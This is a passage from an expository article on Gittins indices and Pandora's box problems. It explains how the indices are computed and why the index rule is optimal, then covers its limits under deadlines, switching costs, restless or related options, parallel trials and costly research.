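Bisection solves the problem again for each λ it tries, but Katehakis and Arthur Veinott found a way to solve it only once. When λ equals the index, the known option is worth as much as the uncertain option in its original state. The agent would therefore do equally well by restarting the uncertain option from that state or switching to the known one. Replacing the switch with a restart removes λ from the problem. After each result, the agent chooses between continuing and restarting, and the index is (1−γ) times the value of the best policy.

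The one-trial example shows that this works. Let W be the value of starting with a fresh copy. With probability p the copy is good and worth 1/(1−γ). Otherwise the agent gets nothing this round and starts again in the next, which is worth γW. So W = p/(1−γ) + (1−p)γW. Solving for W and multiplying by 1−γ gives p/(1−γ(1−p)), as before.

For the doctor, restarting is like having an endless supply of untried drugs, all with the same prior. The doctor drops each drug as soon as a new one looks more promising. At γ = 0.99, the discounted average cure rate under this policy would be 87%, even though the average drug cures only half its patients.

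Katehakis and Derman applied the method to drugs with Beta priors. Their program also has to cut the calculation off at some point, so it runs twice with different assumptions about what happens after that. One run assumes the drug keeps succeeding at its current expected rate, which makes the result too low, and the other assumes it always succeeds, which makes the result too high. The true index lies between the two results, and the gap shrinks as the cutoff moves further out.

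### Options that change for other reasons

Both definitions allow an option to change for reasons other than the agent learning about it. In *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) work through an example of an option with four states, numbered 1 to 4, which give rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4 respectively. Each time the agent uses the option, it moves to another state or stays in the same one, with known probabilities. The discount factor is 0.75.

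One family of algorithms finds the indices in order from highest to lowest. State 3 has the highest reward, 30, which is also its index, since continuing could only lower the average. State 1 has the next highest index. Its reward is only 16, but it has an 80% chance of leading straight to state 3. An agent that starts in state 1 and continues only if it reaches state 3 collects, on average, 16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30 = 34 over a discounted time of 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6. State 1's index is the ratio of the two, 21.25.

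State 2 has an immediate reward of 19, which is higher than state 1's, but its index of 20.37 is lower. The restart method gives the same index. If the agent can return to state 2 at any time, starting there is worth 81.488 in total, and a quarter of that is 20.37. An agent choosing between an option in state 1 and another in state 2 should therefore take the one in state 1, despite its smaller immediate reward.

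### Rewards that follow a normal distribution

Many options have more than two possible results. A drug might lower blood pressure by any amount, for example. If results vary around an unknown average according to a normal distribution, the agent's belief has two parts, its current estimate of the average and the amount of evidence behind it. There are infinitely many possible estimates, but one table is enough for all of them, thanks to a scaling rule:

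index = m + σ × g(k, γ).

Here m is the current estimate, σ is the standard deviation of single results, and k is the amount of evidence, measured as an equivalent number of results. The function g(k, γ) is the index of a standard option with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Under this rule, the learning premium does not depend on the estimate, so adding 10 to every payoff just adds 10 to the index. If σ doubles while k stays the same, the premium doubles too. Noise makes the option more attractive only indirectly, by leaving the agent less sure of the average after the same number of results, which raises the chance that the option is much better than it looks.

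The rule assumes that the agent knows the standard deviation σ. When the agent does not know σ, a similar rule uses an estimate instead, as in *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes*.

### Speed and accuracy

Options with the same kind of prior can share one table of indices, so the work of computing it does not depend on how many options there are. Edwards computed the indices for all 5,151 records that a success-or-failure option can have within 100 trials. This took just over four minutes on one processor, with an accuracy of 0.0001. Indices for normally distributed rewards take longer to compute, because the program has to divide a continuous range of estimates into small steps. Each value of k took about 12 seconds to compute to three correct decimal places, at γ up to 0.99.

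For options with a finite number of states and no special structure, the standard algorithms need about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations for n states. In *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022), Gast, Gaujal and Khun presented the first method whose operation count grows more slowly, in proportion to about n^2.53. Their program takes less than a second for 1,000 states and less than ten minutes for 15,000, which is about the number of possible records of a success-or-failure option within 171 trials.

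Katehakis and Veinott proved that a policy based on nearly correct indices earns nearly as much as the best policy. A small error in an index changes the agent's choice only when two options have nearly equal indices, and choosing the wrong one then reduces the reward only slightly.

The calculation is still hard in some cases. When γ is very close to 1, the program has to compute many steps ahead. Approximations exist for this case, including one in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019). Scully and Terenin regard options with continuous states as a significant open problem, especially when the state takes many numbers to describe. The scaling rule avoids this difficulty for normal rewards by reducing two numbers to one, but most options have no such shortcut.

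All these methods also assume that the agent knows the probability of each result in each state. The doctor knows these probabilities because the prior determines them. For an agent that doesn't know them, Dhankhar and colleagues developed a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the indices from experience, and proved that the estimates converge to the true values. But the agent has to try the options to learn their indices. In the small example they used to compare methods, it chose among five options entirely at random while it learned.

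## Choosing among several options and checking that the rule applies

A doctor with several untried drugs can look up an index for each one and give the next patient the drug with the highest index. Gittins and Jones proved that no policy does better if the problem meets certain conditions. Many real problems fail at least one of these conditions, in which case the rule may still come close to the best possible result or may perform badly.

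### The theorem

The theorem covers problems in which:

- the agent uses exactly one option in each round;
- an option that the agent does not use pays nothing and stays exactly as it was;
- the options are independent, so results from one carry no information about another;
- the agent maximizes its expected total reward over infinitely many rounds, discounted by a constant γ.

Kleinberg (2017) adds in *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index* that the number of options should be finite and that rewards should stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if and only if it always uses an option with the highest Gittins index.

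Suppose a doctor with γ = 0.9 has a standard drug that cures 60% of patients and two untried drugs with flat priors. Each untried drug has an index of 0.703, so the first patient gets one of them. If that patient does not recover, the drug's index falls to 0.500 and the second patient gets the other new drug. If that drug fails too, both new drugs have an index of 0.500, and the doctor uses the standard drug from then on.

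Without the standard drug, the doctor would keep comparing the two new ones. After each had failed once, the doctor might give the second drug to the third patient. If it failed again, its index would fall to 0.380 and the doctor would go back to the first drug. An agent that switches from an uncertain option to a known one never switches back, but an agent choosing among several uncertain options often returns to one it gave up.

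The theorem implies that the choice between two options never depends on what else is available. This is surprising, because a doctor whose first choice fails will fall back on the other drugs, so a better fallback might seem to favor a riskier first choice. Kleinberg shows that this independence is equivalent to the theorem. Suppose the two highest indices are 0.7 and 0.6, and add a sure option that pays 0.65. If other options never matter, the best first choice from the full set must also be the best choice when only one of its rivals is present. By the definition of the index, the option at 0.7 beats the sure payment, and the sure payment beats every other option. The agent must therefore choose the option at 0.7, and removing the sure payment doesn't change that choice. Independence sounds easier to believe than the theorem, but Kleinberg knew of no direct proof of it.

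### Why the highest index is the best choice

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) proves the theorem with an argument about fees that needs almost no algebra. Suppose the doctor has to pay a fee, measured in cures, each time they use a drug. The Gittins index is the highest fee at which it is worthwhile to start using the drug. For an untried drug at γ = 0.9, the index is 0.703. At that fee, the doctor can just break even by using the drug until its index falls below 0.703.

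At that point the doctor would rather stop. Now suppose that whoever collects the fee lowers it to the drug's new index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue, and never raises it again. The fee is then always the lowest index that the drug has had so far:

| Results so far | Index | Fee for the next use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Cure | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Cure, failure | 0.635 | 0.635 |
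| Cure, failure, cure | 0.707 | 0.635 |

When a drug's index is above its fee, as in the second and fourth rows, the doctor expects to gain by continuing to use it. With several drugs, each has its own fee, and the proof takes three steps.

1. No policy makes an expected profit after fees. The doctor can at best break even on each drug, and leaving one for a while to use another does not help. So under any policy, the expected discounted rewards are at most equal to the expected discounted fees.
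2. The index rule breaks even exactly. The doctor loses money on average only by leaving a drug while it is a bargain. Someone who follows the index rule never does that, because they leave a drug only when its index has dropped to a new low.
3. No policy collects more in discounted fees than the index rule. Each drug's fees never rise, and they depend only on that drug's own results. Policies therefore differ only in how they interleave the same sequences of fees, and the discounted total is largest when the highest fees come first.

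Kleinberg illustrates the third step with three options whose fees are 5, 3, 3, 1, …; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, …; and 6, 3, 1, 1, …. Under the index rule, the agent pays 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 over the first eleven rounds. Under another policy, the agent might pay 5, 4, 6, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 1, 2. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 26.4 for the first sequence and 25.5 for the second.

Together, the steps show that no policy earns more than the index rule. The rewards of any policy are at most its fees, its fees are at most those under the index rule, and the fees under the index rule equal its rewards.

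Weber's lecture slides list about twenty other papers that prove or rework the theorem. Goldberg (2017), in *Multi-arm bandits*, gives a proof for options with finitely many states that ignores the order of the agent's choices and adds up the discounted time the agent spends in each state. For any group of states, the agent must spend at least a minimum amount of time there, suitably weighted. It spends only this minimum if it uses states in the group only when every option is in one of them. An agent that ranks all the states and always uses the highest-ranked one available reaches the minimum for every group at the bottom of its ranking at once, which is why the best policy is a ranking.

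Weber also proved that an additional option is worth less the more options the agent already has. Goldberg's figures for untried drugs with flat priors show roughly how large the effect is. With n drugs, a doctor who knew every cure rate in advance would cure n/(n+1) of the patients on average, or 67% with two drugs, 75% with three and 91% with ten. A doctor who could never learn anything would cure half however many drugs there were, and one who has to learn by trying them would fall in between.

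Most of the conditions matter in the third step. The agent can put the highest fees first only because each option's fees don't depend on when it uses that option or what it does with the others. This would not hold if trying one option could damage another, as an irreversible experiment might. Kleinberg lists eight changes to the assumptions and warns that any of them makes the problem hard again.

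### Deadlines and other ways of weighting the future

Suppose there are only two rounds and both count fully. Each option's payoff is the same in both rounds. Option A pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and option B pays 1/2 with probability 5/7 or 1 with probability 2/7. The expected payoff per round is 0.5 for A and 0.643 for B.

An agent that starts with A gets 0.5 on average in the first round. Half the time A yields 1 and the agent stays with A; otherwise the agent switches to B, for an average total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.643 = 1.32. An agent that starts with B gets 0.643 on average in the first round. In the second round it gets 1 with probability 2/7 and otherwise 0.5, whether it stays with B or switches to A, for an average total of 1.29. The agent should therefore start with A.

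Adding an option that pays 0.6 for certain doesn't help an agent that starts with A, because B is still the better fallback. But it raises the fallback for an agent that starts with B from 0.5 to 0.6.

| First choice | Without the sure option | With the sure option |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| B | 1.29 | 1.36 |

The agent should now start with B, although it would not start with the sure option itself. Any sure payment between 0.55 and 0.72 has the same effect. A number computed from each option alone cannot rank A above B in one case and below it in the other, so no index rule is right in both. The version of the Gittins index for two undiscounted rounds is 0.67 for A and 0.72 for B. An agent that follows it starts with B in both cases and, when there is no sure option, loses 0.036, a little under 3% of what it could have had.

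With a constant γ and no deadline, the reversal cannot happen. The remaining horizon is the same in every round, so an option's index does not fall while the agent chooses other options. At γ = 0.9, for instance, the indices of A and B are 0.909 and 0.900, and the agent prefers A to B whatever other options are available. Before a deadline, each round spent on A leaves less time to benefit from B, so B's index falls even when the agent does not choose it.

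Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt with proving that the rule is optimal in general only for geometric discounting, where γ is constant. Lattimore notes that a 2012 paper nonetheless claimed, without proof, that the rule was also optimal with a fixed number of rounds.

The form of discounting matters much less when there is one known and one uncertain option. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, showed that if the discount weights are "regular", an agent that has chosen the known option should stay with it. Weights are regular if the current round's share of all the remaining weight never falls as time passes. The share is constant under a constant γ and rises towards a deadline, so the weights are regular in both cases. The doctor with one new drug and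 20 patients can therefore still use an index, as long as it accounts for how many patients are left. Weights that fall steeply at first and slowly later, as in hyperbolic discounting, may not be regular, and the agent may then do best to take the known option now and experiment later.

When there are several uncertain options and a deadline, choosing the option with the highest index, calculated for the number of rounds left, is a good approximation to the best policy. Lattimore studied this rule for normally distributed rewards and measured its regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option from the start. The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest growth any generally reliable policy can achieve, up to a constant factor. In simulations, the rule was competitive with the best existing methods. An approximation of the index that takes less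 computation also beat Thompson's rule of random assignment, though a more recent method did marginally better.

Niño-Mora's *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* accounts for the falling index by including the number of rounds left in each option's state. With a deadline, every option then changes in every round, whether or not it is used. A more general index exists for options that change while unused.

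### Costs of switching

A doctor who changes drugs may have to retrain staff, and a company that changes methods may have to replace equipment. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that when switching has a cost, no index can be optimal in every problem, even if every switch costs the same.

An index that doesn't depend on which option the agent is using fails, because the agent would pay to switch to an option that is only slightly better. Banks and Sundaram therefore allowed each option two numbers, one for when it is in use and one for when it is idle. They then considered options that pay either 1 forever or 0 forever, where one trial shows which. In their example, γ is 0.5 and each switch costs 0.5. The agent is using option X, which has a 3/17 chance of paying 1, and could switch to option Y, which has a 54% chance.

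Comparisons with sure payments fix both numbers:

- For X in use, the number is 0.300. The agent would leave X only after it had paid 0, and would never come back, so the cost of returning plays no part.
- For idle Y, the number is 0.302. The agent would pay 0.5 to leave the sure payment for Y and, if Y turned out to be bad, another 0.5 to go back.

Any index that handles sure payments correctly must therefore rank Y above X, so an agent following it would switch. But switching now is worth 2 × 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.58, while trying X first and switching only if it pays 0 is worth 0.592, so the agent should try X first.

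The contradiction arises because Y's attractiveness depends on what the agent can return to after leaving it. A sure payment of 0.302 a round is worth 0.604 in total, so it makes sense to pay 0.5 to return to it, and Y's number includes the value of that possibility. Returning to X also costs 0.5, but isn't worthwhile because X is worth only 0.353. A number computed from Y alone cannot account for this difference.

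The problem remains if the agent pays for leaving an option instead of for starting on it. Paying a cost d on leaving is equivalent to paying d on arrival and getting (1−γ)d back in every round the agent stays.

The rule has no exact replacement when switching has a cost, but the cost matters less to a patient agent. For an agent choosing between two sure payments, a switching cost c has the same effect as lowering the idle option's payment by (1−γ)c per round. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 is equivalent to only 0.01 per round. A patient agent that rarely switches probably loses little by ignoring such costs, but an agent that moves back and forth between options pays them repeatedly. An index exists if the agent pays only the first time it uses an option and can return for free, as with research that has an upfront cost.

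### Options that change while unused

Suppose one option pays 10 the first time the agent uses it, in whatever round that happens, and nothing afterwards. Another pays 9 if the agent uses it in the first round and nothing otherwise. Their Gittins indices are 10 and 9, so an agent following the rule takes the 10 first and loses the chance to collect the 9. Taking the 9 first and then the 10 would be worth 18 at γ = 0.9.

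Researchers call options that change while unused "restless". In 1988, Whittle proposed an index for them based on a hypothetical subsidy that the agent receives for each round it leaves an option alone. The index is the subsidy at which using the option and leaving it alone are equally good. For options that stay the same while unused, this is the Gittins index.

Whittle's index may not exist for a restless option. A higher subsidy should make leaving the option alone more attractive in every state, but for some restless options it does the opposite in some states, and then no single subsidy marks the boundary. An option without this defect is called indexable. Even when all the options are indexable, the rule is only approximately optimal. In the example above, Whittle's index is also 10 for the lasting offer and 9 for the expiring one, so it leads to the same mistake. According to *Two-Armed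 Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013), the optimal policy for restless options is in general unknown.

Fryer and Harms found a class of problems in which an index does work. In their example, a student chooses whether to put effort into school without knowing if they have a talent for it. Effort reveals something about their talent and makes later schoolwork easier, while neglect makes it harder. Not making the effort is the known option, and it never gets worse.

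In this case, if the student makes the effort at all, they should make it first, because early effort brings information sooner and delay only makes the uncertain option worse. Once the student gives up, they should never start again. An index with the same formula as Gittins's determines when to give up.

In the ordinary problem, though, an abandoned option keeps its index, so a small improvement in its prospects could bring the agent back. Here, a student who gives up learns nothing more about their talent while their skills decline, so they move further from the point at which effort would be worthwhile. Fryer and Harms conclude that small incentives are likely to work only on students who are close to giving up, and that the longer society waits, the larger the intervention has to be.

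### Related options

If two drugs work in similar ways, a patient's recovery on one is evidence for both. Trying one option then changes the indices of others, so the best first trial may be one whose only value is what it reveals about other options.

Suppose exactly one of ten drugs works, and it cures everybody, while the other nine cure nobody. A laboratory test would show which one works, but it takes up a round and cures no one, so its index is 0. At γ = 0.9, each drug has an index of 0.53, so a doctor who follows the rule tries the drugs one after another, for an expected total of 6.5 discounted cures, compared with 9 if the doctor runs the test first.

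Treating each group of related drugs as one large option does not make the rule apply. Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, point out that there is usually no index even if the groups are independent and the agent knows the best way to choose within each group.

The optimal policy is usually too hard to compute as well, so in practice an imperfect rule has to be judged by how well it performs. Scully and Terenin discuss this for Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to a process that is expensive to run, such as the best settings for training a machine-learning system. Similar settings tend to give similar results, so each run gives information about many other settings. After each run, the program updates its beliefs about all the settings and recomputes their indices as if the settings were independent from then on.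 The rule therefore uses what past runs have shown about related settings but ignores what the next run will show about them. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, it matched or beat most of the established methods on standard test problems. It would get cases like the laboratory test wrong, because that test is valuable only for what it shows about other options.

A similar difficulty arises when the agent can use an option in more than one way. In Scully and Terenin's example with two boxes, opening the closed box costs 1 and is equally likely to reveal 14 or nothing. Suppose the agent may also take that box without looking inside. It should do so if the other box holds less than 2, pay to look if the other box holds between 2 and 12, and leave the closed box alone if the other box holds more than 12. The closed box still has an index of 12, but the index alone doesn't determine whether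 to look first, because that depends on the alternatives. With many boxes the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case exactly in a reasonable time. An agent that could adopt a new method without testing it would face the same kind of choice.

### Options not yet discovered

So far the agent has had a fixed list of options, but a research team can also spend its time looking for new ideas. Pavan and Fershtman treat searching as one more option, which uses up a round, may cost something, and adds a random set of new options to the list. They prove that searching has its own index, and that the agent should search whenever this index is the highest.

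For a simple case, suppose each search takes one round, pays nothing and finds one new option. With probability p, that option pays 1 in every round, and otherwise it never pays anything. If the agent keeps searching until it finds a good option, the index of searching is

γp/(1 − γ²(1−p)).

With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, searching is worth 0.84 a round, compared with 0.92 for an option the agent has already found but not yet tried. The agent should therefore search if its best current option is worth less than 0.84. At γ = 0.9 the two figures are 0.33 and 0.53, so the delay from searching first matters more to an impatient agent.

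If the prospects of searching stay the same or improve, the agent never returns to its old options. It started searching because that had a higher index than any of them, and if the new options disappoint, searching again is still better than going back. But if each search is less promising than the last, the agent may well return to its old options. The index of searching is then also simpler to compute, because the agent can treat the next search as the last one possible.

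The options the agent already has affect its decision to search in only two ways. The agent compares the highest of their indices with the index of searching, and those options may be evidence about what else there is to find. Pavan and Fershtman also show that the agent can become more likely to find options with a positive expected value without having more reason to search, because its decision takes into account only some of what it might find.

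New options may also appear without a search. Scully and Terenin describe results for a single worker who handles randomly arriving jobs one at a time. If a new job is equally likely to arrive at any moment, whatever has arrived before, choosing the job with the highest index still minimizes the average time from arrival to completion. In 1988, Gideon Weiss proved that, for options with finitely many states, the rule can also remain optimal when using an option creates further ones, as when a research project leads to several follow-up projects. The rule is not optimal for every pattern of arrivals, because it may be worth preparing for an arrival that the agent can foresee.

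### Several trials at once

A laboratory with many staff, or an AI system that runs as many copies, can use several options in the same round. Assigning staff or copies to the options with the highest indices is not always best, although it is the natural extension of the rule.

Suppose there are two short projects, which each take one round and pay 1 on completion, and a long project, which takes two rounds and pays 2. Only one copy can work on each project at a time. At γ = 0.9, the indices are 0.90 for the short projects and 0.85 for the long one, so a single copy should do the short ones first, as the theorem implies. Two copies that follow the indices both start on short projects, then one does the long project while the other has nothing to do. If payments are discounted from the end of the round in which they arrive, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 3.26. The copies do better if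 one starts on the long project while the other does the two short ones, because they finish everything a round earlier, for a total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.33.

The loss here comes from the idle copy at the end, so it should matter less when there is always plenty of other work. This fits with Scully and Terenin's report that several studies of queues with multiple workers have found the index rule close to optimal in various senses.

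A larger departure from the theorem arises when copies share what they learn and can all use the same option at once, as they could with a better algorithm but not with a single slot machine. In the earlier example of a known option that pays 0.5 and an untried one with a 10% chance of paying 1 every time, a single agent needed a γ of at least 8/9 to make the trial worthwhile. With ten copies, one can run the trial while the other nine keep using the known option. The trial still lowers the expected payoff in that round by 0.4, but all ten copies benefit if it succeeds, so the expected gain in each later round rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the break-even γ falls to 4/9.

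Copies can also test different methods at the same time. Suppose there are ten such untried methods, all independent, and γ is 0.9. If one copy tests them in turn until it finds a good one, while the others use the known method, the ten copies together gain 19.0 on average over using the known method throughout. If each copy tests a different method in the first round, they gain 25.3. Testing in turn takes 6.5 trials on average, because it stops at the first success, but testing all ten at once brings the improvement sooner. With a lower γ, or if each trial subtracted more from the gain, testing fewer methods at a time could be better. The Gittins index cannot determine how many copies should test, because it measures what an option is worth to a single user who tries one thing at a time.

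## Pricing research that costs money before it pays

So far, an agent trying an uncertain option has given up only the reward another option would have produced in the same round. Research usually also requires spending money upfront. For example, a company pays a team for a year, finds out at the end whether the new process works, and then uses the best process it has. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved this problem by giving each project a reservation price, which is the Gittins index of a project that reveals its value after a single payment. Weitzman called this Pandora's problem, so later papers use the term "opening a box" for paying to learn a project's value.

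### The reservation price

A project has a cost c, which the agent pays at the start, and a value X, which it learns at the end. The delay discounts the result by a factor β, which is γ^t for a project that takes t rounds. The agent knows how likely each value of X is, and the projects are independent. It runs one project at a time and may stop after any of them. When it stops, it collects only the best result it has found, so a second success adds only the amount by which it beats the first.

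Suppose the agent has a result worth z in hand and is considering one more project before it stops. If it stops now, it gets z. If it runs the project, it pays c and later collects X or z, whichever is larger, for an average of −c + β E[max(X, z)]. Since max(X, z) is z plus any amount by which X exceeds z, the two choices are equally good when

c = β E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1−β)z.

The first term on the right is the expected improvement over z, discounted for the delay. The second is what the agent loses by delaying z, which it could have taken immediately. The reservation price is the z that solves the equation. It is a lump sum, unlike λ, which is a payment per round.

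Weitzman proved that the agent does best by following two rules:

- if it runs another project, it should run the one with the highest reservation price;
- it should stop once its best result is above the reservation price of every remaining project.

The equation considers only running a project and then stopping immediately, so it is surprising that the rules are still optimal when the agent may go on to other projects.

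If a project yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and is worth running when the agent has nothing in hand, the solution is

z = (βpR − c)/(1 − β(1−p)).

Without delay, this is R − c/p, the prize minus the average spending per success. Weitzman also interprets z as what the agent could expect to make, given an endless supply of copies of the project, by running them until one returned more than z.

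### Why a worse project can go first

In Weitzman's example, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega technology costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The interest rate is 10% per period.

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and is worth more on its own (55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega). Starting with omega is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9. The formula gives reservation prices of 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha.

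The reason is easiest to see without the delays. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives the reservation prices for that case as 140 for omega and 70 for alpha. If the department starts with alpha, it will always pay for omega too, because even with 100 in hand, a 20% chance of gaining another 140 is worth more than omega's cost of 20. If it starts with omega, it avoids alpha's cost of 15 whenever omega succeeds, which saves 3 on average. Starting with omega is therefore worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

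Beyhaghi and Cai also report a later explanation of why the rules are optimal, similar to Weber's argument about fees. Suppose an investor pays the cost c of each project and, if the agent uses that project, takes any value above its reservation price. Without delay, the reservation price is the level at which the investor's share is worth exactly c on average. The investor therefore breaks even if the agent always uses a project that comes in above its price, and loses otherwise. The agent is left with values capped at the reservation prices, and can do no better than to get the highest of them. An agent that follows Weitzman's rules gets the highest capped value and also lets the investor break even. In the example, the capped values are 55 or 70 for alpha and 0 or 140 for omega, and the higher of the two averages 78.

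All this assumes that the department can run both projects. If it can afford only one, it should choose alpha. Weitzman warns that the rules don't determine which projects to choose when their number is limited.

### What delay does to the order

Scully and Terenin add a long shot to their example of the two boxes. The agent still has 10 in hand and can pay 1 for an even chance of 14 (project 1). It can now also pay 1 for a 20% chance of 18 (project 2). With no delay, the reservation prices are 14 − 1/0.5 = 12 for project 1 and 18 − 1/0.2 = 13 for project 2, so the agent should try project 2 first. That plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 if the agent starts with project 1.

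An agent that looks only one project ahead gets this wrong. With 10 in hand, the expected improvement before costs is 2 from project 1 and 1.6 from project 2. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin point to cases where it is arbitrarily large.

Now suppose that each project also takes time:

| β per project | Price of project 1 | Price of project 2 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | Project 2, then project 1 if it fails |
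| 0.99 | 11.7 | 12.3 | Project 2, then project 1 if it fails |
| 0.95 | 10.8 | 10.1 | Project 1, then project 2 if it fails |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 | Keep the 10 |

The order reverses at β = 0.974. Delay hurts the long shot more because it usually fails, and the agent, having waited without a payoff, must then wait again for the next project. Below β = 0.948 the long shot is not worth running, and below 0.917 neither project is.

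These figures are for an agent that cannot use its 10 until it stops, so each project also delays the 10. A company with a working method is better off because it can keep using the method during the research. Weitzman handles this case by counting only a project's savings over the current technology and setting the fallback to zero. If the 10 is the total value of a method that keeps running, project 1 adds 4 with probability 1/2 and project 2 adds 8 with probability 1/5. At β = 0.9 their reservation prices are then 1.45 and 1.57. Both are above zero, so the agent should run project 2 first and, if it fails, project 1. If the agent had to wait for the 10, it would run neither. Project 1 is now worth running at any β above 0.5, so an agent that can research and produce at the same time needs much less patience.

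Patience also affects X. A method that saves 1 in every round after the agent adopts it is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Suppose finding such a method costs 20 and takes ten rounds, with a 10% chance of success. Before subtracting the cost, the expected discounted gain is about 9 at γ = 0.99, so the project loses money, and about 99 at γ = 0.999, so it is worth funding. Almost all of the difference comes from how much the agent values savings in later rounds, rather than from the ten-round wait.

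Weitzman notes that 1−β can also stand for the chance that a project causes an accident, ending the search and destroying everything found so far. In the table, a 5% risk of such an accident would reverse the order, as the delay does.

### Why only good outcomes affect the price

The formula depends on X only through max(X − z, 0), so the distribution of results below z doesn't affect the reservation price. If project 2 paid 9 when it failed instead of 0, its expected value would rise from 3.6 to 10.8, but its reservation price without delay would still be 13. The agent runs a project now rather than later only because a high result would let it stop. A result of 9 wouldn't let it stop, so the chance of getting 9 is no reason to run the project early. That result could still raise the value of the whole plan if the agent had less than 9 in hand.

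A project's price rises when its payoffs are more spread out at the upper end. If two projects each cost 1 and there is no delay, one that pays 14 with probability 1/2 has a price of 12, while one that pays 70 with probability 1/10 has a price of 60, although both pay 7 on average. Weitzman concludes that unlikely projects with high payoffs are prime candidates for early research, even though they may be less likely to supply the result the agent finally uses.

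The argument requires that the agent can discard a bad result, as someone can after testing a process in a laboratory. It does not apply to someone who can learn the process's value only by releasing it into a river.

### Projects in stages

In Weitzman's model, the agent pays the full cost before it learns anything. Real projects often begin with a pilot, and the agent can drop them halfway. Weitzman noted that his model leaves this out, and suspected that similar rules would still apply. They do when the projects are independent. Beyhaghi and Cai credit Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) with showing that each project then has a reservation price at every stage, and that the agent should always advance the project with the highest current price.

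The agent can find these prices by working backwards from the last stage. For example, a version of project 2 without delay splits its cost into 0.25 for a pilot and 0.75 for the main phase. The pilot is equally likely to raise the chance of success from 20% to 30% or to lower it to 10%.

- After a good pilot, the price is 18 − 0.75/0.3 = 15.5.
- After a bad pilot, it is 18 − 0.75/0.1 = 10.5.
- Before the pilot, it is the z at which the pilot just pays for itself. With that much in hand, the agent would continue only after a good pilot, so ½ × [0.3 × (18 − z) − 0.75] = 0.25, and z is about 13.8.

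The total cost and the overall chance of success are the same as before, but the price has risen from 13 to 13.8 because the agent can now avoid some spending. With 10 in hand, the agent runs the pilot first. If the pilot goes badly, it puts the project on hold and turns to project 1, whose price is 12. If project 1 fails, it comes back and finishes the long shot, whose price after the bad pilot is 10.5, still more than 10.

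Some projects also produce something usable along the way. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Staged Pandora's Box*, give the example of training a model, where each saved checkpoint may be good enough to use. They allow any chosen set of stages to yield results the agent can keep, and prove that the index rule remains optimal if the projects are independent and every stage has a cost. They also examine the option to return to a paused project. This option can be valuable when results are uncertain, as in the example above, but has no value when the agent can predict them exactly.

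As with related drugs, the rule is no longer optimal when one project reveals something about another. Vu and colleagues construct a family of problems in which two candidates, A and B, depend on the same unknown fact. If the agent can keep B's intermediate result, the best starting candidate switches from A to B, back to A, and then to B again as the fact becomes more likely. If the agent can't keep it, starting with A is always best.

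Reservation prices also don't account for deadlines, and *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which following them is arbitrarily worse than the best plan. The option with the slightly higher reservation price offers a rare jackpot, and an agent who tries it first gives up a better chance of a payoff from the other option.

### Adopting something without testing it

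Weitzman's agent has to pay to inspect a project before it can choose it. But a company can often buy a new machine without a trial, and a student can accept a place at a university without visiting. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied the case where the agent may skip the inspection.

In Doval's example, each visit to a school costs 0.25 and shows how good a match it is:

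| School | Possible values | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (25%), 2 (50%) or 5 (25%) | 4 |
| B | 0 or 3 (50% each) | 2.5 |
| C | 0 (67%), 1.5 (28%) or 10 (5%) | 5 |

Suppose only A and B have admitted the student. The prices indicate visiting A first, which is right if a visit is required before accepting an offer. If visits are optional, the student should visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student can accept A unseen, because A is better even at its worst, and save the cost of a second visit. If B is worth 3, the student should visit A too. This plan is worth 2.63, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first and 2.5 for accepting A at once.

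With all three schools available, the student visits C first. If C is worth 1.5, the student visits A next, but if C is worth 0, the student visits B next. No fixed order is optimal, so no list of prices is enough to guide the search.

Doval adds a second number for each option, the backup value. This is the fallback at which the agent is indifferent between inspecting the option and taking it unseen. For A it is 2, so the student should visit A only with a fallback between 2 and 4. These two numbers are enough to find the best choice when there is only one uncertain option. With several, Weitzman's order remains optimal only in special cases, for example when inspections all cost the same and the options differ only in how widely their values spread around a common average.

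Good approximations exist for the other cases. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, an agent that decides in advance which options it would inspect before taking can always get at least 80% of the best possible value. The best plan is also fairly simple, since it changes the order of inspection at most once. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies both numbers to choosing which AI model should answer a request when estimating a model's performance in advance costs something.

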